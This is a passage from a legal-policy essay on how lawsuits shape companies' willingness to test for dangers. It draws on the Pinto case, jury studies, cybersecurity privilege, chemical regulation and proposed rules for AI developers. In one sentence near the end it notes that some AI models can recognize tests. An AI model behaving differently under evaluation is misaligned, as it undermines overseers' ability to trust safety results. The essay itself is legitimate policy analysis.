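The best-known example of a company's tests helping a plaintiff is the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). In 1972 Lilly Gray's new Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway, and a larger Ford hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The Pinto caught fire. Gray died, and her thirteen-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered permanently disfiguring burns.

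Ford had crash-tested the Pinto during its development. At 21 miles per hour, the impact drove the fuel tank forward and punctured it. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe when hit by a car of the same size at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The test results reached the executives who approved the Pinto, and the former head of Ford's crash-testing program testified that they went ahead to save money. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced this to $3.5 million, which the appeals court upheld.

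Without the tests, Grimshaw would have found it much harder to prove that Ford knew about the danger, which could give a company a reason not to test. But Ford could also have avoided the punitive damages by fixing the car, which would have prevented many of the injuries too. The prospect of regulation also gave Ford a reason to test, since it wanted to see whether the Pinto would meet a proposed federal standard for fuel leaks.

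Most people who have heard of the Pinto remember a different document, a cost-benefit memo. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford waited eight years to make the car safer because a cost-benefit analysis, which put a price on human life, showed that acting sooner wouldn't be profitable. The memo compared the $137 million total cost of a change, at $11 a vehicle, with $49.5 million in benefits, most of which came from valuing 180 lives at $200,000 each.

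Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected the popular account in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). According to a summary on Overlawyered, a blog critical of personal injury lawsuits, he found that the memo was about rollovers in American cars generally, not rear-end collisions involving Pintos. Ford used the federal safety agency's figure for the value of a life to assess a proposed regulation, not to estimate what it would have to pay in lawsuits.

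Schwartz's correction doesn't clear Ford. According to the appeals court, in April 1971 Ford executives discussed another report, on how much the company would save by delaying fixes to its fuel systems. Nine years after Schwartz's article, MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* still repeated the popular version, in which Ford used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 change to the Pinto. Executives who know only this version may think it is dangerous to write down any such analysis, even for a regulator.

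### How jurors react to risk analysis

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether jurors penalize companies for analyzing risks. He asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service how they would decide a case about a car accident. In some versions, but not others, the manufacturer had compared the cost of a safer design with the injuries it would prevent. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done this analysis, even if it was sound. Awards were larger when the company had placed a higher value on life, apparently because participants used its figure as a starting point.

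Viscusi also describes real verdicts. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analyzed the costs of preventing burn injuries. The trial judge reduced the award to about $1.1 billion. In *Jimenez v. Chrysler*, a six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had considered a new latch part that would cost 50 cents per van, plus $100,000 for tooling. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeals court overturned.

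Viscusi thinks jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a child's life when they should compare the total cost with the total benefit. But a jury that did this calculation properly could still have condemned Chrysler. Fitting the part to a million vans would have cost $600,000, which is worth paying to save a single life. The real dispute was whether the old latch was dangerous, which Chrysler denied.

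Viscusi's experiment is also better evidence of how people react to a company pricing safety than to one testing for it. People may resent a company that puts a dollar value on their lives without resenting one that looks for dangers. The participants also answered individually, whereas real jurors discuss a case together. Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for weighing risk against cost, but the size of the awards depended on how the trial presented the analysis. His *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors. A company's lawyers might therefore reasonably worry about a memo that puts a dollar value on lives, but these studies give them little reason to tell engineers to stop testing.

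### What AI companies have done

Nobody appears to have shown that lawsuits have made an AI developer test less or write less down. Such evidence would be hard to find, since a test that nobody ran leaves no record. But plaintiffs already use AI companies' own safety work against them. Adam Raine's parents, for example, cite OpenAI's published results from tests of long conversations. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT, is also suing Microsoft, alleging that the company approved GPT-4o through a joint safety board "with full knowledge that safety testing had been truncated." The estate would have found it harder to accuse Microsoft of knowing anything if the company had stayed out of the safety review.

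The same lawsuits also give companies a reason to test, since the two sides dispute whether OpenAI tested enough. For a danger as well known as suicide, that reason probably outweighs the fear of finding something bad. It may not for dangers that plaintiffs haven't thought of yet.

Cybersecurity provides stronger evidence that the threat of lawsuits affects what companies write down. For "How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity" (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed dozens of people who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often took control of investigations to keep the findings out of court. Some told investigators not to write a report, or not to recommend improvements. The company then knew less about how to prevent the next breach. AI companies' lawyers have much the same incentives after a model causes harm.

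### What lawsuits bring to light

In "An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules" (2022), Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira defend negligence because it gives plaintiffs more reason than strict liability does to investigate a company. If the plaintiffs' findings become public, the company's reputation may suffer. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that this reputational damage deters companies more than the money they lose in court.

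Ramakrishnan thinks the argument has force but doubts that plaintiffs would stop investigating if they no longer had to prove fault. Evidence of bad conduct can still increase punitive damages and, in practice, awards for pain and suffering. He also thinks it may be wrong to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation mainly because the public would benefit.

However, a lawsuit can reveal only information that already exists. The Raines could cite OpenAI's results only because the company had run the tests. If companies respond to lawsuits by investigating less, later plaintiffs will have less to find. Lawsuits therefore work well for learning how a company handled a known danger but poorly for learning about one that nobody has studied.

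### Making ignorance more expensive

Companies can already be liable in negligence for risks they should have known about, but punitive damages usually require actual awareness of a risk. California courts have partly closed this gap. In *West v. Johnson & Johnson* (1985), a toxic shock syndrome case, the company had received repeated complaints of vaginal infections from people using its tampons but hadn't tested the product adequately. According to a later decision quoted by the legal research company Alexi, adequate testing would have revealed a link, so the jury could find that the company had consciously disregarded people's safety. A developer that takes complaints seriously would have to do little more to comply with this rule, but the rule doesn't cover developers that have had no warning.

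Wagner would go further with chemicals. If a manufacturer hadn't done minimal testing, the court would presume that its product caused the victim's illness, and the manufacturer would have to prove otherwise. If it had tested the product comprehensively and found it safe, nobody could sue. Manufacturers would have five to ten years to prepare. A Missouri court did something similar in *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988). A chemical plant's neighbors couldn't prove exactly what they had breathed, but the court ruled for them because the company had made proof impossible by failing to record its toxic releases.

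Under Wagner's plan, some companies would pay for illnesses they didn't cause, and some victims of well-tested products would get nothing. The plan would also be harder to apply to AI than to chemicals. Wagner suggests one or two short laboratory studies as the interim minimum for a chemical, but there is no agreement on which dangers a minimal test of a general-purpose model should cover. Immunity based on testing would be especially risky for AI because some models can recognize tests.

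Berger would have made companies liable for failing to research and disclose risks, without requiring victims to prove that the product can cause their kind of illness. This would punish ignorance more directly, but companies might have to pay people their products never harmed. Lin (2010) would treat failure to test as a public nuisance, which is a wrong against the whole community. A court could then order tests before anyone had proved an injury, though it would have to decide which tests were worth the money.

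Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages, on top of compensation, when a developer loses a lawsuit and one of the following is true:

- It didn't discover and disclose the harmful incident, or take reasonable steps to do so.
- It didn't employ competent independent investigators to look periodically for that kind of risk.
- It caused a catastrophe after leaving out a precaution that a comparable developer used, and the precaution might have prevented the harm.

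After a catastrophe, directors and officers could also be personally liable. If patients would win only one in five cases against a company like Cedar, raising their damages by slightly more than half would make the test worth running for the company. But the extra damages apply only after a plaintiff wins, so they have no effect when the company's ignorance prevents anyone from winning. They could also bankrupt a small developer that missed one incident, and personal liability might discourage cautious people from joining a company's board.

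### Keeping safety work out of court

Legislatures could also reduce the legal risk of knowing about dangers by preventing plaintiffs from using companies' safety analyses against them. Companies can already protect some of this work by involving lawyers, but the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege covers communications, not the underlying facts. Some courts have recognized a privilege for self-critical analysis, beginning with a 1970 case about a hospital's internal reviews, but others have rejected it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to routine safety reviews because companies have good reasons to conduct them anyway.

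Congress has gone further with road safety. It offered states money to fix dangerous roads, but states had to identify those roads first and worried that crash victims would use the findings in court. Congress therefore barred plaintiffs from using the information. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a case about a woman who died at a dangerous intersection. The protection covered information the county had compiled for the federal program, but not records the sheriff had made for law enforcement.

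A similar law for AI could bar plaintiffs from using tests that a developer runs for a regulator, while still letting them use its ordinary engineering records. Broader protection would mostly hurt injured people. If a privilege had covered Ford's crash tests, Grimshaw would have lost his best evidence of what the executives knew. Protection seems acceptable only if the developer has to report any danger the tests reveal to someone with the power to act on it.

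The rule against using later repairs as proof of fault offers limited protection. Its purpose is to keep companies from leaving products dangerous for fear that fixing them will look like an admission. But in *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), the First Circuit held that the federal rule doesn't cover an investigation after an accident, because investigating doesn't itself make the product safer. The rule also applies only to changes made after the plaintiff's injury. AI developers update their models often, and the rule would cover a June patch in a suit over a May injury but not a July one.

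Extending the rule to investigations would protect developers but disadvantage people who need the company's own account of what went wrong. It also might not change companies' behavior much. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would avoid improving its product, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep the improvement out of evidence. Developers would probably keep testing for the same reason when a danger is likely to injure many people who can prove their cases.

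### Requiring tests by law

Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability can solve the problem, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks and let independent experts or officials check their work. If every developer had to run certain tests, none could gain an advantage by skipping them. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that direct regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only partly do what he recommends, since they focus on what large developers disclose about their methods.

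Chemical regulation shows how a testing law can fail. In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency the power to require tests, and a committee recommends which chemicals need them. Wagner cites a 1990 government report that the committee still lacked exposure information for more than 1,700 of the 2,226 chemicals it had identified. If regulators have to justify each test, they may need information they can get only from the companies or from the test itself. An AI law would work better if it required a basic set of tests for every powerful model and let regulators add to it.

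Required tests would cost developers money, which would burden small developers most, and might delay useful products. Some companies would do only the required tests, so courts would still need to ask whether a reasonable developer would have looked for a danger those tests didn't cover. How much the tests helped injured people would depend largely on whether they could see the results. If the law kept the results confidential, Cedar's patients would find it no easier to win in court, but Cedar would at least know that it needed the pharmacists.
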